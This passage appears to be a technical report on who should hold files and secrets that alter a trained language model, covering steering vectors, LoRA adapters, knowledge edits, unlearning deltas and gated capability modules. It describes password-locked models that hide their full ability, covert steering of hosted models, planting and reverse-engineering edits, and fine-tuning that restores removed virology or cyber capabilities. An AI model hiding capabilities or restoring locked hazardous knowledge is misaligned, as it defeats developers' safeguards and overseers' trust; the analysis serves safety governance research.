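# Who should hold the keys that can alter a trained AI model's behavior

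## What the keys are and what it means to hold one

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but a file of a few kilobytes can make a finished model agree with its users less often, and a secret not much larger can restore a skill that the developer locked away. Here, a *key* is any file or secret that changes a trained model's behavior or restores a capability someone removed or locked. Developers, companies that build on models, individual users and outside bodies could all hold keys, and who holds them affects who can misuse a model, who can tamper with it and who is responsible for the result.

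In computing, "key" has an older meaning, a secret number used to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. This report always calls that a *cryptographic key*.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient size for examples. It has 8.19 billion weights in 36 layers, according to the dimensions listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). At two bytes per weight, they take up about 16 gigabytes. Text passes through the layers one after another, and between layers the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. The length of this list is the model's *width*. The numbers in it are *activations*, which exist only while the model processes a particular input, whereas the weights are the same for every input.

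Qwen3-8B is an *open* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Only the developer and hosting companies have the weights of a *closed* model, and everyone else sends requests to a server. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model as well as run it. Open models trail the leading closed models by less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

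*Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that adjusts the weights for some purpose. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other ways of adapting a model: prompting, which changes the input, and steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. The paper rates ordinary fine-tuning as hard to reverse and the other two as easy. This is true for someone who has only the new weights, but anyone who kept the old weights, or a record of the difference, can easily restore them.

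### The kinds of key

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that software adds to the activations at a chosen layer to push the model's behavior in one direction. Its length equals the model's width, so a vector for Qwen3-8B takes up 8 KiB. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) use one in *AI Steerability 360*, an IBM toolkit, against sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking. They subtract it at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model. When a user introduces herself as a researcher with a strong view and asks whether the model agrees, the unmodified model agrees, while the steered one replies that there is no global consensus. People already share such vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) lists a company that sells steering as a hosted service, a popular program that loads a vector with a single command-line option,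 and ready-made files for Llama-3 and Mistral-Large on the sharing site Hugging Face.

A *LoRA adapter* is a pair of thin matrices produced by fine-tuning. The software multiplies them together and adds the result to one of the model's weight matrices. An adapter file usually holds many such pairs. A setting called the rank determines how thin the matrices are, and the smallest rank that the hosting company Groq accepts is 8. At that rank, a pair for one 4,096-by-12,288 matrix in Qwen3-8B contains 131,072 numbers, while the matrix itself contains 50 million. One such pair in each of the model's 36 layers takes up 9 MiB in total. Cloudflare, which also hosts models, says adapters are usually a few megabytes, while some fully fine-tuned models are tens of gigabytes.

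A *knowledge edit* is narrower. It alters the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact or subject, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. To find the fact, the editing method uses an *edit key*, the pattern of activations that the subject produces at one point in a layer. *AnyEdit++* (2026) uses the input to the layer's output matrix as that point. In Qwen3-8B, this edit key is 12,288 numbers long, or 24 KiB. An edit key works as an address and changes nothing on its own. The simplest kind of edit combines it with 4,096 numbers of new content, for a total of 32 KiB.

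Edits to a model work, but they can also affect facts they weren't meant to change. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used a leading method to make 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The model then preferred the new answer in 99% of cases, but its score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged fell from 89% to 69%.

Developers sometimes use further training to remove a capability from a model, a process called unlearning. The *unlearning delta* is the difference between the weights before and after. *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) corrects and rescales this delta after the training has finished. Anyone who has the delta and the unlearned weights can subtract the delta from those weights to recover the original model. It is also the largest key, with one number for every weight that changed. For Qwen3-8B, it could be as large as the model itself, which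 is 16 gigabytes.

Some models are trained to keep a capability in its own group of parameters, called a *capability module*, so that whoever runs the model can switch it off or leave it out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 49.2 million parameters, which take up nearly 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

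*Unlocking keys* can be far smaller, because they need not contain learned numbers. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train a model that behaves ordinarily until someone rearranges a few of its published weights according to a secret list. They calculate that the list for a one-billion-parameter model would take up 16.7 KiB, compared with 16 MiB for an adapter of roughly comparable effect. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a blunter design in which the whole model is useless without the key, a small set of correct parameter values.

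Most of these keys work on only one model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives its 7-billion-parameter model a width of 4,096, the same as Qwen3-8B's, so a steering vector made for Qwen3-8B has the right length for it. There is no reason to expect the same effect, though, because the two models learned their activations separately. Groq tells customers to fine-tune the exact version of the base model that it runs, or their adapters will not work properly. A key also does nothing without the weights it was made for, so someone with an adapter for a closed model still depends on a company that can run that model.

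### System prompts and classifiers

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation. A *classifier* is a separate program that reads the user's request, or the model's answer, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Both change what users receive, sometimes more than a steering vector would. Both also raise the question of who may rewrite the prompt or switch the classifier off.

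Miehling and colleagues sort methods of control by where they act: on the input, on the weights or architecture, on the activations, or on the process that turns the model's calculations into text. Keys generally act on the weights, architecture or activations. System prompts and blocking classifiers are not keys, because they act outside the model. A system prompt is part of the input, and a blocking classifier can work without changing the model.

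The distinction matters in practice once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable an external filter. But disabling a filter does not restore a capability module that the developer left out of the download.

El Feghali and colleagues describe earlier work, from 2024, in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. Such a password is an awkward case because it enters as ordinary text, just as a system prompt does. It still counts as a key, since training changed the weights so that the model holds back its full ability until the password appears.

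### The five powers of custody

*Custody* of a key means possessing it together with the power to do something with it. There are five powers worth keeping apart:

- to use the key
- to authorize others to use it
- to copy it
- to withdraw it, by deleting it or stopping it from working
- to see the record of its use

Someone with an adapter and an open model on a private computer has all five powers, except control over copies already given away. When the model runs on a company's servers, the powers are split among different parties.

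Microsoft lets customers fine-tune models from OpenAI and other developers on its cloud service. The customer supplies the training examples, has exclusive use of the resulting model, and can delete it at any time. But Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that fine-tuned models on one of its hosted services "can't be downloaded".

Microsoft keeps considerable power over the OpenAI models its customers fine-tune. It shares the power to authorize a model, because an automated safety evaluation rates each one as deployable or not deployable. It can also withdraw access, by limiting or suspending customers whose use looks abusive. And it sees part of the record, because software checks what customers send and receive for signs of abuse, and Microsoft may select a sample for review, in some cases by its own employees. Some customers get approval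 to turn off the human review, though automated review may continue. OpenAI, which trained the underlying model, does not get the customer's prompts, answers or training data.

Encryption has a limited effect on this. Microsoft lets customers add a second layer of encryption with their own cryptographic key, but it protects the model only in storage. The service has to use the unencrypted weights to answer a request.

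Groq's arrangement shifts one of the powers to the customer, who trains the adapter elsewhere and uploads it. Groq stores it and runs it for that customer alone. The customer can keep the original and take it to any other host that offers the same base model, so deleting Groq's copy may not eliminate the adapter.

### Who could hold a key

*Developers* are the obvious candidates because they trained the model and have its weights. If they removed or locked something in it, they also had the key first.

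*Users and deployers* are the people and organizations that use the model. A deployer is an organization that runs a model in a product or service, whether or not it trained the model. Microsoft is a deployer when it hosts an OpenAI model, and so is a hospital that builds a tool on an open model. Users and deployers usually base their claim to a key on need. For example, a virology laboratory has a use for a virology module that most customers do not.

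*Third parties* neither made the model nor use it. They could be auditors, regulators, courts, or companies that hold keys in *escrow*, releasing them only under agreed conditions. As Microsoft's terms show, the five powers can be split among different holders.

### Four tests for any arrangement

Guarding a key file achieves little if an outsider can produce an equivalent from the public weights and some examples. Kinds of key differ enormously in how easily they can be remade. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed one unlearning method, so an attacker would hardly need the delta. El Feghali and colleagues found that knowing 85% of their secret list helped almost as little as knowing 5%.

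**Can anyone withdraw a leaked key?** Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. The same is true of a leaked key. Changing the lock does not help much if the locked weights are public, because the old key still opens the old copies.

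**Who is harmed if the holder abuses it?** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights are closed. Keys pose both kinds of risk. A customer who misuses a virology module endangers strangers. A developer that quietly adds a steering vector to a hosted model wrongs its own users, who can't refuse it. Withholding a key can also do harm because, as Roland and colleagues put it, the capability that helps one user cure a disease can help another synthesize one.

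**Can outsiders tell that someone used a key?** An edit or a subtracted delta changes the weights, so a person who has both versions can compare them. A steering vector acts only while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. On a hosted service, the provider may have a log that its customers never see. One possible remedy is *attestation*, signed evidence from hardware or software about what code and model are running, but it requires the operator's cooperation. If someone applies a steering vector to an open model at home, any record will be on that person's own machine.

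## How steering vectors, adapters and edits work, and who can remake them

A steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a knowledge edit each add something to the numbers a model calculates with. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for a model two numbers wide, and it helps show how much a holder gains by keeping such a key secret.

### Steering vectors

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formally. They collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in formality, such as "I regret to inform you that the meeting has moved" and "hey, meeting's moved, sorry". They run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Then they average the activations for the formal texts, average those for the casual texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, v. While the model writes, software adds it to the activations h at that layer:

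h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the writing toward the casual end.

In a model with a width of two, the formal texts might average (3, 1) and the casual ones (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). If the current activations are (1, 1), an α of 0.5 moves them to (2, 0.5), closer to the formal average. An α of 10 moves them to (21, −9), far from the activations of any ordinary text. The later layers weren't trained on activations like these, so the output may well be nonsense.

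An early version of the method took the difference between just two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs so that the quirks of individual pairs, such as topic or length, would tend to average out. Some traits still make poor vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering has a larger effect and pushes fewer inputs the wrong way when the differences within individual pairs point in nearly the same direction as the overall average.

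Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of increasing steering strength. It changes *preference*, which is how strongly the model leans toward the trait, and *utility*, which is whether the model still does the task. If the task is to write a restaurant review, a glowing review and a scathing one both have high utility, but a string of repeated words and stray symbols has low utility even if many of the words are positive. In tests on two models, preference rose roughly in proportion to small changes in strength and then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

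The proposed explanation is the same as in the two-number example. Ordinary text keeps activations within a limited region, and a big enough push moves them out of it. Curves based on this idea fit the measurements closely, which is decent support, although other explanations could produce similar curves.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much steering a model can take before it gets noticeably worse at other things. It tests four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven behaviors, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, but not formality. Raj computed each vector from between 204 and 900 pairs of contrasting answers and chose the layer where it had the most effect. He then looked for the strength that changed the behavior most without lowering the score on any of three standard tests by more than a set number of percentage points.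 The tests cover general knowledge, science and common sense. Finally, he tried the same settings on new questions.

With four models, seven behaviors and two directions, there were 56 combinations to try.

| Permitted loss on each test | Combinations with a usable strength | Of these, held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
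| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest setting, the behavior changed as intended on new questions in 23 of the 24 cases. When a combination failed, it was usually because it didn't meet the requirement to preserve the model's other abilities. Some of those failures may be due to the strict statistical test, which a combination passed only if the pessimistic end of its error range stayed within the limit. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviors, which shows that the steering vectors' effects were specific to them.

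The 3-point limit did not cover abilities outside the three tests. With it in force, scores on a set of math word problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Steering also had less predictable effects on free-form writing than on multiple-choice answers. On a five-step scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added, as intended. But hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether its vector was added or subtracted, so subtracting it might not make a model more truthful.

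Steering too strongly can have other effects too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering toward compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while steering toward honesty left their length stable. The closest work to the formality example is *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), in which people rated how comprehensible the steered text was. The raters disagreed more at higher strengths, and their ratings depended on the prompt as well as the strength.

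A vector file alone is therefore an incomplete key, because its user also needs to know the right layer and a sensible strength, which vary between models. The best layers Raj found were about 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The user also has to check for side effects, such as changes in safety behavior.

### LoRA adapters

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method and call the adapter's two thin matrices B and A. The adapted matrix is:

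W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W.

The adapter's smaller size limits what it can add. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to eight, and B multiplies each of the eight by its own fixed pattern of 4,096 numbers. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add mixtures of these eight patterns. This is enough for many purposes. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice, even though the full matrices had a rank as high as 12,288.

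Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. The training software runs the model on examples and adjusts only A and B to make the desired answers more likely. A scaling factor multiplies the product, so someone can later turn the adapter's strength up or down, as with a steering vector.

Training adapters instead of the whole model cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 adapters on two matrices in each layer, the file for each new version of the model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could store 100 customized versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

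The holder of an adapter can keep it as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding BA to W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and anyone who has BA can subtract it to recover W. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) that merging is impractical for a host that serves many adapters, since each would need its own copy of the model.

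Merging an adapter into a model's weights affects custody. If the adapter is kept separate, deleting it from a server restores the original model on that server. Someone who receives only the merged weights has no adapter to delete, but they can work out the change if the original weights are public.

### Knowledge edits

An editor has to find a fact in a model before changing it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this. The researchers first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the model predicted Seattle. Next they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the activations at a single point to their normal values, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

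They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little of it came from attention, which moves information between tokens.

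Their editing method, ROME, treats the output matrix of the feed-forward part as a look-up table. A pattern of activations k goes in, and the matrix returns another pattern, Wk. To change where the Space Needle stands, ROME takes three steps:

- It finds the edit key k\*, by averaging the subject's activations over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- It searches for a new value v\*, an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalizes outputs that change what kind of thing the model thinks the Space Needle is.
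- It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*, with as little disturbance as possible to everything else.

The formula for the last step is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the gap between the output the editor wants and W's current output, scaled to the right size. C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia, of the input patterns that ordinary text tends to produce. Using its inverse shifts the change toward patterns that are rare elsewhere. The raised T means the list is written as a row, so multiplying Λ by it gives a matrix. That matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

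For example, let W and C both be the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The edit key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The divisor is 1. Multiplying the gap by the row (1, 0) gives an update with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to W gives a new matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

This matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as the editor wanted. It still leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the edit did not affect that input. Subtracting the update restores the identity matrix exactly.

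The edit also changes the output for inputs that are partly like the edit key. The original matrix turned (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the new one turns it into (0, 2). Real subjects overlap in this way, which probably explains part of the damage to neighboring facts that Suresh and Hariharan measured after 2,000 edits. When Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 single edits on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

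### Detecting and reversing edits without the record

Someone with only the edited weights has no update to subtract. In the small example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) now produce the same output, and the new matrix doesn't show what (1, 0) used to produce.

Edits to real models are easier to reverse. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a single mask, a list of which edited weights to switch off, and it reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of edits it had not seen. When they applied the same mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. If so, the old answer is still in the model, and a repair only has to stop the edit from suppressing it.

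Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found a way to reverse edits without training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which standard software can calculate and sort by size. An edit has to be strong to override a fact, so they expected it to show up among the largest pieces, and they removed up to 15 of those. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original answer for about 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. GPT2-XL and GPT-J are the older models, so success on one old model is a weak guide to new ones.

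The repair removed the false answer more often than it recovered the true one. In Llama 3, the planted answer survived in about 6% of cases, and the original came back in 80%. One edit had made GPT2-XL place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow, and the repair restored the original answer, Athens. But a repaired Qwen2.5 still gave Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The repair did not lower Llama 3's scores on six language tests.

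The same operation gives a rough test for tampering. Removing the largest pieces changes the output of an edited model more than that of an unedited one, even on unrelated text. For Llama 3, removing different numbers of pieces produced an average of 1.84 different continuations per text in edited models and 1.36 in unedited ones, which is not a large gap. Youssef and colleagues also trained models to name the planted answer from the edited matrix alone. On Llama 3, these models were right 96% of the time, and 91% of the time for types of fact absent from the training examples. An investigator could therefore learn that someone had planted "Glasgow" before knowing which question it was meant to answer.

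Removing the largest pieces undoes every edit at once, including corrections that the owner wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to undo only chosen edits. It shrinks individual numbers within the largest pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. In one test on GPT2-XL, deleting whole pieces left the model's answers unchanged for only 21% of the edits that were supposed to stay, compared with 74% for the selective method. The method requires someone to identify the bad edits first, and the evidence that edits can be separated covers only moderate numbers of edits.

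By contrast, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes changes to the weights as hard to revert without the original model. Both views are partly right, because the methods above usually recover the old answer but never the old weights. A success rate of 63% or 80% is also poor for anyone who needs to be sure, so a saved copy of the original is still by far the best remedy.

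A record of an edit can also help people find the information that the edit was meant to remove, such as a person's phone number. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit's subject can be identified from the difference between the weights before and after it. Given both sets of weights, knowledge of the editing method and a list of candidates, the attack identified more than 99% of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B. The old weights always contained the information, but people can use the edit to work out which subject to look for. Mixing decoys into the update made the attack much less effective. A developer who publishes a model, edits out a secret and publishes the new version should therefore expect people to compare the two.

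### One formula for all three

Xu and colleagues argue that steering vectors, adapters and direct changes to a layer's weights are all the same kind of thing. A layer's basic operation is to multiply its input h by a matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. Every one of these methods changes W, b or both:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ are their strengths. A LoRA adapter sets ΔW to BA. A steering vector leaves W unchanged and uses v as Δb. ROME fits as well, because its update is a rank-1 ΔW with Λ in place of B and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ in place of A. ROME calculates these two factors from a formula, while LoRA learns them from examples.

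For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the sizes compare as follows.

| Change | What it adds to the output | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | the same list for every input | 4,096 |
| Rank-one edit | one pattern, in proportion to how well the input matches the edit key | 8,192 |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 | a mixture of eight patterns that depends on the input | 65,536 |
| Unrestricted change | anything that a matrix and a bias can produce | 16,781,312 |

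Vectors, adapters and direct weight changes share a formula, and Xu and colleagues found that they also behave similarly in practice. When they varied the strength of each, they got similar curves for all three, in which preference leveled off and utility fell as the strength moved away from zero. So a holder can apply an adapter too strongly, in much the same way as a steering vector.

People can also convert one kind of key into another. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to work out changes to a model's weights. This matters for detection because the resulting edit, unlike a steering vector, leaves a trace in the weights.

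Later training may hide such a change without removing it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports on models that were fine-tuned after steering had been built into their weights. In some cases the behavior largely went back to what it had been before the steering. Yet along the edited direction, the weights had moved only 0.4% of the way back on average, and never more than 2%. An inspector who tested only such a model's behavior could conclude that the steering was gone, even though comparing the weights would show nearly all of it still there.

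The two-number example shows the most important limit of this equivalence. The edit turned (1, 0) into (0, 1) and left (0, 1) alone. Adding the steering vector (−1, 1) also turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but steering adds the same vector every time, so it turns (0, 1) into (−1, 2). A fixed vector can't change only one fact. That requires a change that depends on the input, as it does in an edit or an adapter.

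Where a change is applied also affects how it works. A layer normally adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. Wu and colleagues note that a steering vector usually acts after this addition and a bias change before it, so the two behave differently in training. A steering program can also apply its vector to only some tokens. The 2023 work on Llama 2 added its vectors only after the end of the user's prompt, whereas a change to the weights or the bias applies to every token.

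Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far steering can imitate fine-tuning. For small changes, the two have nearly the same effect if the steering comes late enough in the layer, with an error that grows with the square of the change. They also differ in which parts of the layer's output they can change. That output is x + F(x), where x is the layer's input and F(x) is the result of its feed-forward calculation. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part can change F(x) but not x, while steering at the end of the layer acts on the sum and can't treat the two parts separately.

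In practice, the gap may be small. Adila and colleagues trained a more flexible kind of steering, in which the vector added depends on the model's activations. Averaged over tasks and models, its accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. Combining steering with weight changes improved on the better of the two by up to 3.8%, so each evidently did something the other could not.

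### Who can remake them

Steering vectors, adapters and edits require only the model's weights, some examples and a computer that can run the model. Anyone with the examples and the computer can therefore use these methods on an open model.

A steering vector takes the least computation to make. Raj used at most 900 pairs of answers, and computing a vector from that many takes 1,800 short runs of the model and no training. Choosing a layer takes more runs, because Raj tried each vector at every layer in both directions. For sycophancy, with 300 test questions and a 32-layer model, that comes to 19,200 runs, which is still very little computation compared with training a model.

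The simplest recipe, a plain difference between averages, does not always work well. On one of Xu and colleagues' tests, it raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 50% to 53%, while a vector of the same size trained on examples reached 97%. But training does not take many examples either. Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors and rank-4 adapters from 72 pairs of answers per concept, with one answer in each pair containing the concept and the other not. They used another language model to write the answers.

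An edit can require only one example. The editor needs the subject's name, the new answer and a sample of Wikipedia text to compute the table C, which can be reused for every later edit to that layer. Adapters are the most demanding of the three methods because they require training, which takes extra memory. Ostermann and colleagues count this as a drawback of adapters in general. Adapters are still feasible to make, because they are designed to make training less demanding.

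A remade key will not be identical to the original, but it only needs to produce about the same behavior. Someone who wants a model to respond formally can use a vector whose numbers differ from the developer's. If the resulting behavior is about the same, keeping the original secret has done nothing to stop them. The same is true of changes that weaken a model's refusals.

Keeping an adapter or steering vector secret offers more protection when the examples used to make it are hard to get. A hospital might train an adapter on thousands of its own patient records. An outsider with the same open model could make some kind of medical adapter, but not one that reflects those records. Good examples also produce better vectors, so a developer with unusually clean data may have a better vector than its imitators. Because the data is scarce in both cases, the holder should guard it at least as carefully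 as the adapter or vector file.

Outsiders without the weights can't average a closed model's activations if the server returns only text, and a vector from another model is no substitute. They can still ask for the behavior in a prompt, which is often at least as effective as steering. Wu and colleagues' improved training narrowed the gap between the two, but prompting still did better. Outsiders may also be able to train an adapter through the developer's or host's service, as Microsoft's customers do, but only on terms that the company sets and can enforce.

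So for these three kinds of key, who holds the file matters much less than who holds the weights. A developer that publishes a model and keeps its formality vector private may face less competition, but this doesn't stop anyone from making the model formal.

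## Keys that restore a removed or locked capability

Steering vectors, adapters and edits are easy to remake because they draw mostly on what the weights already contain. Other keys restore a capability that a developer has removed from a model or locked inside it. Guarding such a key makes sense only if the capability is missing from the published weights or inaccessible without the key, which is often not the case.

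### Unlearning deltas

Restoring a model from its unlearning delta takes one subtraction per weight. Suppose two weights are 0.8 and −0.3 before unlearning, and 0.5 and 0.1 afterwards. The delta is −0.3 and 0.4, and subtracting it from the new weights gives 0.8 and −0.3 again. A holder who stores the difference with the opposite sign adds it instead.

A developer can keep the delta secret only if it never published the original, since people could otherwise compare the two versions.

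Keeping the delta secret may protect very little, because an attacker can often restore the capability without it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied six common unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the text it was supposed to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single pass of fine-tuning on that text restored accuracy to about 77%.

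This test assumes the attacker already has the forgotten text, and even a model that had never seen that text would learn something from it. But Xu, Yue and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on other text from the same field and on unrelated text. Performance improved in both cases too, though more slowly. A model can't learn what it has forgotten from unrelated text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

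Knowledge like this is *suppressed*, meaning that the weights still contain it but unlearning has stopped the model from using it. *Absent* knowledge is not in the weights, so the model has to learn it from scratch. One way to tell them apart is to fine-tune the unlearned model alongside a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model learns the material much faster, the knowledge was only suppressed.

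A low test score doesn't show whether a capability was removed or only locked. Repeated or aggressive unlearning sometimes made a model fail at nearly everything, including what it was meant to keep. Clever prompts could not restore these models' abilities, but fine-tuning restored some of the models almost completely. Xu, Yue and colleagues found only one case in which a model seemed to lose the target knowledge permanently and keep the rest.

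The delta is still worth guarding when it restores something an attacker can't get any other way, such as a set of private records. For general subjects like virology, guarding the 16-gigabyte delta does little good if a short training run has nearly the same effect.

### Keeping a capability in its own module

Removing a capability cleanly is easier if the developer plans for it before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology.

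Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text, using a calculation called the gradient. SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) lets text labeled as biology adjust only a reserved set of parameters. On some of the other text, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

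Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text the model needed to match one trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
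| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, the SGTM model had about as little biology knowledge as a model never trained on the articles. An attacker could still restore that knowledge, but needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the roughly 137 million tokens in the full training set.

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Next to the feed-forward part of every layer, which they call the core, GRAM adds a smaller feed-forward module for each restricted subject. Training their 800-million-parameter model worked like this:

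1. They labeled the training text as general, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp code.
2. On general text, the core did the work and the training adjusted it. One time in five, a randomly chosen module ran and learned alongside it, so that the core would work equally well with modules on or off.
3. On virology text, the core and the virology module ran together. Training always adjusted the module, but it adjusted the core only half the time. The other three modules stayed off.
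4. When someone uses the finished model, the software adds the outputs of whichever modules that person may use to the output of the core, and it leaves out the rest.

The formula for the last step is:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off. Each m can also take values in between. As Roland and colleagues raised m for one module from 0 to 1, that module's capability came back gradually, while performance on general text stayed the same.

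Letting virology text adjust the core half the time is a compromise. In tests on a smaller model, never adjusting the core gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at everything else. Always adjusting it produced the best model, but switching a module off then removed much less of the capability.

### How well the modules work

Roland and colleagues compare models by their *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.8 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 80% of its training. Ideally, the ratio is 1 or more for everything the model should keep and 0 for everything it should lose.

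The 800-million-parameter model learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject. The baseline was filtering, which leaves the restricted text out of training. Filtering is the most thorough method, but it needs a separate model for each combination of subjects, so testing five combinations took five training runs. GRAM needed one run and did about as well as filtering on both the capabilities it kept and those it removed.

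It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The paper gives exact figures for a much smaller, 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories sorted by topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden topics.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
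| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
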